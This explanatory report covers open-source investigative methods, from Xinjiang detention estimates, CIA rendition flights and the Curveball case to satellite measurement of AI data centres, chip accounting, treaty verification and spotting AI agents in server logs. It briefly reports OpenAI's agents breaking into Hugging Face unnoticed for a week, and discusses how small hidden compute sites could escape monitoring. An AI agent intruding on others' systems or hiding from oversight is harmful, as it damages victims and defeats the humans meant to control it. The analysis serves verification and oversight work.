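China's account changed as the evidence accumulated. In August 2018 its representatives told a UN committee that there was "no such thing as re-education centers". By October the Xinjiang government had passed legislation authorising them. China then described them as schools that people were free to leave, and said in 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. The state media outlet Global Times called the map findings "wild guessing" in *Netizens, local residents disprove satellite imagery-based accusations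 on Xinjiang* (2020). When the UN office published its assessment, China replied that it rested on "disinformation and lies", according to South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

After October 2018 the main dispute was therefore whether people were free to leave, and witnesses were the best evidence on that. OHCHR interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the facilities. No former detainee had been able to leave or go home for a visit. More than a third of the 40 had never told their stories publicly, so they were less likely to be repeating an account already in the news. OHCHR used leaked documents only where other evidence agreed with them. It concluded that arbitrary detention had occurred on a large scale.

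The total number of detainees is still uncertain. The well-known figure of one million came from two studies in 2018. Zenz used a leaked table of detainees in 68 counties. He put the detention rate at 10% where minorities were the majority, assumed half that rate elsewhere, and got an upper estimate of just over a million. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a campaign group, interviewed eight people from eight villages, who gave rates between 8% and 20%. It applied 10% to all of Xinjiang and got 1.1 million. The two results agree, but eight villages are a tiny, non-random sample. Zenz later raised his estimate to 1.5 million and then 1.8 million, according to Radio Free Asia's *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang’s Internment Camps*.

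Some estimates count everyone who was ever in a camp, while others count those inside at one time. The rate from the police files includes people in ordinary prisons, so it can't be compared directly with either kind of estimate. OHCHR said it could not confirm any total, though it was satisfied that the camps held a substantial proportion of the minority population. Batke calls the estimates credible but imprecise, which still seems right.

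### Flight logs and a fitness map

One advantage of incidental records over leaks and witnesses is that the people who made them usually had no reason to lie about the hidden activity. An airport, for example, logs landings so that it can charge for them. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA secretly flew suspected terrorists to its own prisons and to countries where they risked torture, a practice called extraordinary rendition. The agency could hide the prisoners, but its aircraft had to use ordinary airports, file flight plans and display a registration number.

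Hobbyists all over the world photograph aircraft and post the pictures with the date, place and registration number. In October 2001 a Pakistani newspaper reported that masked men had put a student on a Gulfstream jet at Karachi airport, and printed the jet's registration number, N379P. In 2004 the Swedish television programme *Kalla fakta* reported that the same jet had taken two Egyptian asylum seekers from Stockholm to Cairo in December 2001. The public American aircraft register listed its owner as Premier Executive Transport Services, a company in Massachusetts. When The Washington Post looked for the company's officers, it found post office boxes and recently issued social security numbers, but no sign that the officers were real people.

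Flight records are most useful when investigators can compare them with a witness's story. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian police had seized him by mistake at the end of 2003 and handed him to Americans, who flew him to Afghanistan. A Spanish plane spotter had photographed a Boeing 737, N313P, in Majorca on 23 January 2004. Its flight records showed that it went on to Skopje that evening, then to Baghdad and Kabul. El-Masri's passport had a Macedonian exit stamp for the same day. He could not have looked up the plane's route before telling his story, so the match was strong evidence for it. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account as proved beyond reasonable doubt.

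The records showed where an aircraft went but not who was on board. In 2007 the European Parliament counted at least 1,245 CIA flights through European airspace or airports over about four years, and noted that not all of them had been used for rendition. The same planes also carried staff and supplies, so a landing alone was weak evidence that a prisoner was on board. Investigators for the Council of Europe also found that some flight plans had named a false destination to hide landings near a secret prison in Poland. More evidence emerged when an aircraft company sued a broker in New York over unpaid bills, because the court file included invoices and logs for rendition flights.

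The soldiers exposed by Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, had also left records without meaning to. In November 2017 the company published a world map of its users' routes, built from about a billion activities, with busier routes shown more brightly. The following January Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that military bases were easy to find on it. A soldier's run would be lost among thousands of others in a city, but hardly anyone else used the app in rural Syria, Afghanistan or Niger, so a bright loop in an otherwise dark area there probably came from foreigners, most likely soldiers.

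Many of the bases were already visible in satellite images. The map also showed how people used them, including their jogging circuits and possibly the routes of patrols. It did not show which country's soldiers were running, and aid workers or oil crews in a remote compound could have produced a similar loop. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned its personnel from using location-tracking features on devices in operational areas.

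### Curveball

The case of Curveball shows the danger of relying on insiders. Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi engineer who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He first said he had embezzled government money. Later he told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had helped build germ-weapon laboratories on trucks. The BND questioned him until September 2001 and refused to let the Americans interview him.

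According to the Los Angeles Times article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, the Germans questioned Curveball in a mixture of Arabic, English and German and wrote summaries in German. They sent these to British intelligence and to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which translated them into English and wrote its own summaries for the CIA. CIA artists then drew the trucks, and analysts studied the drawings. The Germans later said that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. He had only heard rumours about a fatal accident in 1998, but the version that reached Washington described him as an eyewitness.

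The October 2002 American intelligence estimate that misjudged the aluminium tubes also asserted that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon plants, and credited this to several sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three had ties to an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another retracted his story in 2003. The Los Angeles Times reports that all three turned out to be frauds.

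Other apparent confirmation also came from Curveball or from public information. A CIA memo from December 2002 noted that several foreign intelligence services found him credible, but they were judging the same man's story. The memo also mentioned that his design would work and that buildings he had described existed. An engineer inventing the story could have got both right. UN inspectors had suspected since the 1990s that Iraq might use mobile laboratories, and had stopped ice cream trucks in Baghdad to look for them but found none. Analysts were more inclined to believe Curveball's story because it fitted that suspicion, but the suspicion was not evidence that the laboratories existed.

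Suppose a defector's account like his is four times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they do not. Someone who was 20% sure beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) should then be 50% sure. Four independent accounts of the same quality would multiply the odds by 256 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) and should make that person more than 98% sure. But if three of the four are worthless, the person should still be only 50% sure. Analysts can avoid this error by tracing each report back to the person who first saw or heard what it describes, and counting those people instead of the reports.

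Satellite images could have shown that the story was false. Curveball had described trucks driving in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf, south-east of Baghdad, but images showed a wall across their path. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. American analysts set the discrepancy aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites, an explanation that could be used to dismiss almost any conflicting image.

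Some officials also doubted Curveball himself. The only American official to meet him before the war, in May 2000, noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Tyler Drumheller, the head of CIA spying in Europe, says that a German official warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball was probably a fabricator, and that he passed this warning on to senior officials. The CIA's director and deputy director denied hearing any such warning, but *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

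On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated the defector's "eye-witness account". The invasion began the next month. Investigators in Iraq then learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

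### How long secrets last

People often argue that a large secret programme can't exist because somebody would have talked. In 2016 David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to put numbers on this in the journal *PLOS ONE*. His formula for the chance that a secret has come out after t years is

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

where N is the number of people who know and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.

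Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed, he assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, and got a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. Flawed forensic work at the FBI gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure, to be generous to conspirators. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have reached a 95% chance of exposure in under four years.

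That conclusion is safe enough, but the model is much less useful for smaller secrets. His lowest and highest values for p give very different chances that a secret comes out within two years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 84% |

All three of his examples are secrets that came out, so they can't show how many others have lasted. The head counts are also doubtful. The 30,000 people were roughly the agency's whole workforce, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. The Malaysian workers who made Libya's centrifuge parts believed they were working for the oil industry, so they had no secret to reveal. The Tuskegee study wasn't properly secret either, since its doctors published results in medical journals for decades.

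The formula also has mathematical problems. The factor that multiplies t can never exceed 1, so a secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. Martin Robbins pointed out in the magazine Little Atoms that, in the original paper, the chance that a secret had already come out went down over time if the people who knew it died off, which is impossible.

Real cases are inconclusive. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and the public learned little about its main achievement until 1974, 29 years after the war. With Grimes's lowest p, a secret of that size would have a 31% chance of lasting that long, so its survival is not very surprising. A secret can also leak to a rival who has every reason to keep quiet about it. Soviet spies got inside the wartime American atomic bomb project, which was largely hidden from the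 public.

The lack of a leak is useful evidence against a suspected activity only when a great many people would have had to know about it. With a hundred insiders, it should barely change the odds that the activity took place.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Legal protection can make insiders more willing to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it. General whistleblower laws were of limited help, because they mostly protect people who report a crime or a broken rule, and much of what worries AI safety staff is legal.

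California addressed part of this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or inside the company rather than to a newspaper. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

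The European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Unlike California's law, the directive can also protect people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, proposed nationwide protection and would have stopped companies from using contracts to waive it.

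These laws will probably help regulators more than outside investigators, since most protected reports go to officials who keep them confidential. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary, but it will combine the reports and leave out names. It is also too early to tell whether the laws have made employees more likely to speak. Employees also can't report what nobody at the company has noticed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and for a week afterwards there may have been nobody at OpenAI who knew enough to report it.

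Insiders matter most for work that leaves few physical traces. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would limit both large AI training runs and research into better training methods. They would check training runs mainly by tracking chips and monitoring their use. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check the research, which a few people can do with little equipment.

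## Locating and measuring AI computing from outside

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and they give off a great deal of heat. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026), so their owners usually have to put large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. A site also needs a substation to connect it to the grid and backup generators. Building all this takes a year or more, and satellites can photograph each stage.

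The chips are also hard to buy discreetly because their production depends on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Investigators can therefore count the chips and ask who has them, as well as look for the buildings.

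### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure them. Most candidates come from company announcements, news stories, social media and other people's databases. Some reports give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found new buildings on it and matched them with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

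From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. To tell them apart, researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of generators and a substation, all at the same site. Each is common elsewhere, since hospitals have generators and factories have substations, but few other buildings have all three in such quantity.

One example is a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp image shows seven cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's researchers had collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that estimate a unit's cooling capacity from its footprint and the number and size of its fans. For the seven towers, the formula gives 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or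 about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

The next step is to work out the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A data center's cooling capacity exceeds its IT power because lights and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch assumes that a Google site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power and that its cooling capacity lies between those two figures. The Omaha building's IT power should therefore be between 175 and 210 MW.

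The researchers then estimate how many chips that would run:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

This second overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch sets it at 1.74. If the researchers don't know which chips are inside, they assume the kinds the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. Finally, they convert the total into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

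If the Omaha building has 190 MW of IT power, and each of its chips draws 1,000 watts and performs like 2.5 H100s, it would hold about 109,000 chips, or 273,000 H100-equivalents. If it held older chips that drew 700 watts and performed like one H100 each, the total would be 156,000. A wrong guess about the chips can therefore throw off the estimate as much as a large error in measuring the power.

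| Step | Evidence | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the site | News, announcements, satellite images | Nobody may have mentioned it |
| Identify the cooling units | Sharp images | The wrong type can make the result absurd |
| Estimate power from the fans | Formulas fitted to product specifications | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time |
| Estimate H100-equivalents | The owner's likely chips | A factor of 1.75 in the Omaha example |

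Researchers at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers. Their cooling-tower formula gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of its size. The formulas also don't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

In theory, a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the formula gives, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI compared its results with other evidence, such as a site's reported number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But the researchers had used some of the same cases to adjust the model, so it may do worse on new sites. Using more sources helps: for the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the researchers found estimates from six sources,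 ranging from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and settled on 147 MW. Comparing the results with another group's is harder. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has a similar model but sells its findings privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database's latest totals are 99 sites and 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch finds most of its sites because somebody has written about them, which the owner of a secret data centre would try to prevent, so the 46% can't be used as an outsider's chance of finding one.

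### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch's November 2026 study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia is a harder test of the method because the researchers had no American permit files to use. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings at the campus, in Horinger, and the main visible difference is on the roofs. In an image from August 2026, one building in the north zone has three cooling towers and another has no visible cooling, while the buildings in the south zone have many more towers. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the north zone as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

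A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses signs of activity to date the start of operation. One satellite image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which can occur when a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment and a turning blade appears in a different place in each. Using these signs, along with parked cars and the end of building work, the researchers dated the start of operation at three buildings to June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. The fourth had shown no sign of use. A local government notice said that it had passed a completion step around 23 September, and the researchers allowed three more months for installing servers.

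The dates also helped them estimate which chips were inside. They assumed that Huawei puts chips to work four months after selling them, and looked up what it was selling at the time. They also assumed that about 76% of the server racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district, which gave 170 MW for the three working buildings. From this they estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or one chip for every 1.5 kilowatts. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

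That range is narrow enough to support the study's main conclusion. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's database, and even the top of Horinger's range is less than a tenth of that. (Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, and the newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers that to about 5.5%.) But the range is too wide to rank Horinger among Chinese sites. Epoch's estimate for a data centre at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is 123,000, so either site could be larger.

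Cottier and Bye also checked their estimate against Huawei's total sales. Horinger would account for about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which they consider plausible. Half or twice as many chips would also have been plausible, so this check could catch only a very large error. They searched China's major data centre hubs for other large sites, but would have missed a site hidden elsewhere.

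### Counting chips instead of buildings

In chip accounting, analysts estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold, subtract those whose owners they can identify, and treat the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. Companies often don't publish exact sales, so Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts can also do this for one country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. That figure excludes smuggled chips and China's own chips.

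Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, used Epoch's data to estimate how many AI chips worldwide are unaccounted for by subtracting the traceable ones from the total. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

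The true number could be higher than this ceiling. The calculation has the same weakness as William Lee's attempt to find Soviet weapons spending by subtraction, because a 5% error in the total of 20.2 million would be another million chips. The reduction from 4.5 million to one million also rests on a judgement about what further research would find. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, either. A company whose chips are all on the list could keep some of them at a secret site, by choice or on its government's orders.

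Chip counts and building counts aren't fully independent. Epoch AI notes that some of its chip ownership figures come from its own analysis of data centres, so an error in measuring a building could affect both counts.

A million chips in one place is also unlikely because they would be very hard to hide. At about 1 kilowatt per H100, they would need around 1 GW, nearly as much as Colossus 2. A government that wanted to conceal that many would do better to spread them over dozens of smaller sites.

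### How small a site can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which a data centre stops looking different from its neighbours.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other places with similar cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
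| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. But the country has millions of commercial buildings, so even 3% leaves many candidates, and analysts would need other evidence to narrow them down. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and a satellite image would show nothing unusual.

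Electricity records, too, are less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most shops and offices use far less at night. This pattern stands out at 10 MW, although cryptocurrency mines share it, and the US government has identified 137 of those. A 0.1 MW data centre is hard to pick out among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Investigators also need the electricity company to share its records, which it is unlikely to do if its own government is hiding the site.

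Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They think deliberate hiding makes it impossible to rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. A government could put the chips in an old factory that already has cooling towers and a high-capacity power line.

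The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open analysis. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised all those above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW. The largest of the four drew 3.2 MW, so the results do not show whether the program can recognise data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

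The limit also applies to power, and the amount of computing per megawatt depends on the chips. By Epoch's figures, the American site Colossus 2 gets about 1.2 H100-equivalents from each kilowatt of IT power, and Horinger gets about 0.5. A 10 MW site would have about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's mix of chips, but fewer than 5,000 with Horinger's Huawei chips. As chips become more efficient, more computing will fit into buildings too small for satellites to pick out.

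### How a treaty could combine the evidence

Several groups have proposed ways for governments to check each other's AI computing under a future agreement. Most of these methods require the other side's consent, but the proposals show how much the groups would trust the evidence available without it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary national intelligence work, and only the last may be possible without the other government's agreement. The paper treats satellite images and open-source information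 as less reliable supplements.

They want so much overlap because a violator can choose where to cheat. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a sensible violator would build a hidden one. The whole system would then have only a 30% chance of catching the violator, even if inspections of declared sites improved.

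Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking every chip from the factory onwards to trying to detect secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. They also expect training one model across many sites to become easier, so a violator might not need a large building and could instead link several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none left. Newer chips could also report their rough location by exchanging messages with servers around the world, since the delay increases with distance. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake its location.

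Tracking chips from the factory works best for those not yet made. A government could hide some of the millions sold before the agreement began, and finding those would take the informants and intelligence work that Baker and colleagues emphasise. The two proposals therefore fit together quite well, but neither is ready. According to both, much of the technology still needs research and development.

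Detection gets harder as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Such clusters are about 600 times smaller than the facilities satellites can reliably identify, so the treaty would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips and on people willing to share what they know.

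### What capacity does not reveal

Even a perfect measurement of a data centre wouldn't show who was using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services, so a system's location doesn't establish who its users are. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, but Anthropic as its user. For the data centre at Ulanqab, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok. Rental agreements are often secret, so an investigator who traces some activity to a data centre may find out who owns it but not who was using it.

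It is also hard to tell what the chips are being used for. The fans at Horinger turn whether the chips are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Even with measuring devices inside the building, which outside observers lack, Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably distinguish types of work by the chips' power use if a government was trying to fool them.

Capacity is weaker still as a sign of AI agents. Once a company has trained a model, it can run an agent on a small number of chips, and thousands of agents belonging to different customers can share the same machines. Knowing that a site has 81,000 H100-equivalents hardly helps to determine whether it is running agents. The figure limits how many agents the site could run, but even that limit is uncertain because the unit measures how fast chips can calculate, which matters most for training. China probably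 bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. If the two were equally good at it, China's H20s could do nearly seven times as much of that work as the official conversion suggests.

AI companies know how they divide their chips between training, research and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making this division public, along with two other measurements, on the grounds that the world can't currently see what happens inside these companies.

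### Anthropic's figures and the falling cost of training

Outsiders seldom learn whether their estimates of training compute were right. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

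Within a day, Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware Anthropic used to train its Opus 4 models. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he lowered it from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to a guess of about 25,000. His earlier estimate had depended on Anthropic's likely profit margin, the efficiency of its chips and the number format used in training. Outsiders can't observe any of these, and several small errors in the same direction can easily double the result.

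Kaplan's statement is a limited check. It is the company's own account, and it covers only "most" models. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The statement is also about the computing used for individual models, so it does not show that Epoch overestimates the size of data centres. An outsider could count a company's chips correctly and still overestimate a training run by assuming it used more of them than it did.

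The more serious problem for detection is that training a capable model may take less computing than outsiders had assumed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers performs about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would take 146 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A facility near the limit of what satellites can reliably find could therefore do as much computing in about five months as it took to train many leading models.

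Better training methods (algorithmic progress) will make this easier. Nesov guesses that the newest methods get about three times as much from the same computing. With a threefold gain, about 3,300 H100s could do the same job in the same time. A second threefold gain would reduce that to about 1,100, and their cooling would look like a hospital's. Each gain shrinks the physical traces of a given level of AI ability, even if nobody tries to hide them.

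backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Nesov is less sure, because it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. If better methods cut the cost of a model by two thirds, a company can also spend the savings on a stronger one, so the most advanced projects may go on needing very large sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given ability forever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, which would give governments time to prepare defences before others could build the same thing.

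Regulators face a similar problem, because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that the company had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, a tenth of the one it had previously supported. About 1,000 H100s could reach the lower threshold in five months. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he also said relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Estimates of training compute would not have revealed the break-in either, but the agents left evidence of it in Hugging Face's records.

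## Recognising AI agents in network traffic and server logs

Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in because the intruders had to send commands to its machines. Any AI agent that works on other people's computers generates traffic, and at least four parties can record part of it.

### What each observer can see

| Observer | What it can record | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website visited | Each request, its time and source address, and behaviour on the page | The agent's instructions and who gave them |
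| Network carrier | The addresses at both ends, and the size and timing of encrypted data | The content |
| Cloud host | The customer who rents the machine, and how much data it sends | The content, and often the purpose |
| Model provider | The customer's account, the instructions and the model's output | Agents that run on anyone else's model |

An outside investigator can usually get only the first kind of record, from a website owner who chooses to share it. Hosts and model providers keep their records private unless they publish some of them or a court orders them to hand them over.

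The model provider has the best view of how attackers use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, could sort attackers' methods into a standard catalogue because Anthropic had spent a year investigating attackers' use of AI. Victims see much less. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), AI assistance leaves no visible sign in many incidents, so AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. Sophos had proof in one case because the attackers' development software was still on a device it could examine. In a similar case mentioned in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks identified an attacker's model from files the attacker had accidentally exposed.

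A carrier may also be unable to identify an agent by its connection to a model. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that this connection often runs through a content delivery network shared with unrelated services, or through a reseller with an innocuous name. If the model runs on the user's own computer, there is no such connection.

### The clues in a visit

A source address shows which network a request came from. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six AI agents, several ordinary bots and their own browsers to websites they had built for the purpose (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, always arrived from the same network. Agents running on a laptop had the laptop's address, just as a person using it would. Two other cloud services, Browser Use and Skyvern, normally arrived from addresses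 that didn't look like they belonged to data centres.

With every request, a browser sends short lines of text called request headers, which give details such as its name, version and preferred language. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that two headers named different browsers in 93% of requests from one agent, AutoGen.

A connection fingerprint comes from the first message of an encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The list varies between programs, so it often exposes a simple script that pretends to be a browser. It is less useful against AI agents, because most of them operate a real browser. Kang and colleagues found that the order of the list split their six agents into two groups, but the order probably depended on the hardware the agents ran on.

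Timing can separate agents from simpler bots. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared people, ordinary bots and agents on a test shopping site. The typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for ordinary bots, probably because an agent waits for its model to choose each step. But agents and people had similar visit lengths, typically about 40 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for ordinary bots.

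Finally, a website can run a program on its pages to record clicks, scrolling and pointer movements. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a certain panel, and only two of their six agents clicked it. Another agent filled in forms without pressing any keys.

| Clue | Is it automated? | Is it an AI agent? | Who operates it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence | Can lead to a host that knows its customer |
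| Request headers | Good evidence if they conflict | Sometimes name the product | Only if the agent declares itself |
| Connection fingerprint | Good evidence for simple scripts | Weak if the agent uses a normal browser | Hardly any evidence |
| Timing | Good evidence if very fast | Moderate evidence | Hardly any evidence |
| Behaviour on the page | Good evidence | The best evidence in tests | Hardly any evidence |

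None of these clues shows whether the operator intended what happened. An account is better evidence of who the operator is, but it can also mislead. Tang and Saadé (2026) explain in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that logs usually tie an action to an account, address or session. An agent may log in once, carry out thousands of actions and work for several people at the same time, so the account may not show who asked for a particular action.

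### How accurate the tests are

Combining clues works very well in the laboratory. Fayolle and colleagues' software identified the right kind of visitor 60% of the time from addresses alone, 45% from connection fingerprints alone, 93% from browser details such as screen size and the reported number of processor cores, and 99.3% from all the clues together. Kang and colleagues got 77% from connection fingerprints, 82% from headers, 86% from timing and 100% from behaviour on the page. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical at the network level, and only their behaviour separated them reliably. Behaviour takes time to observe, and after three requests the combined method's score was only a little over 60%.

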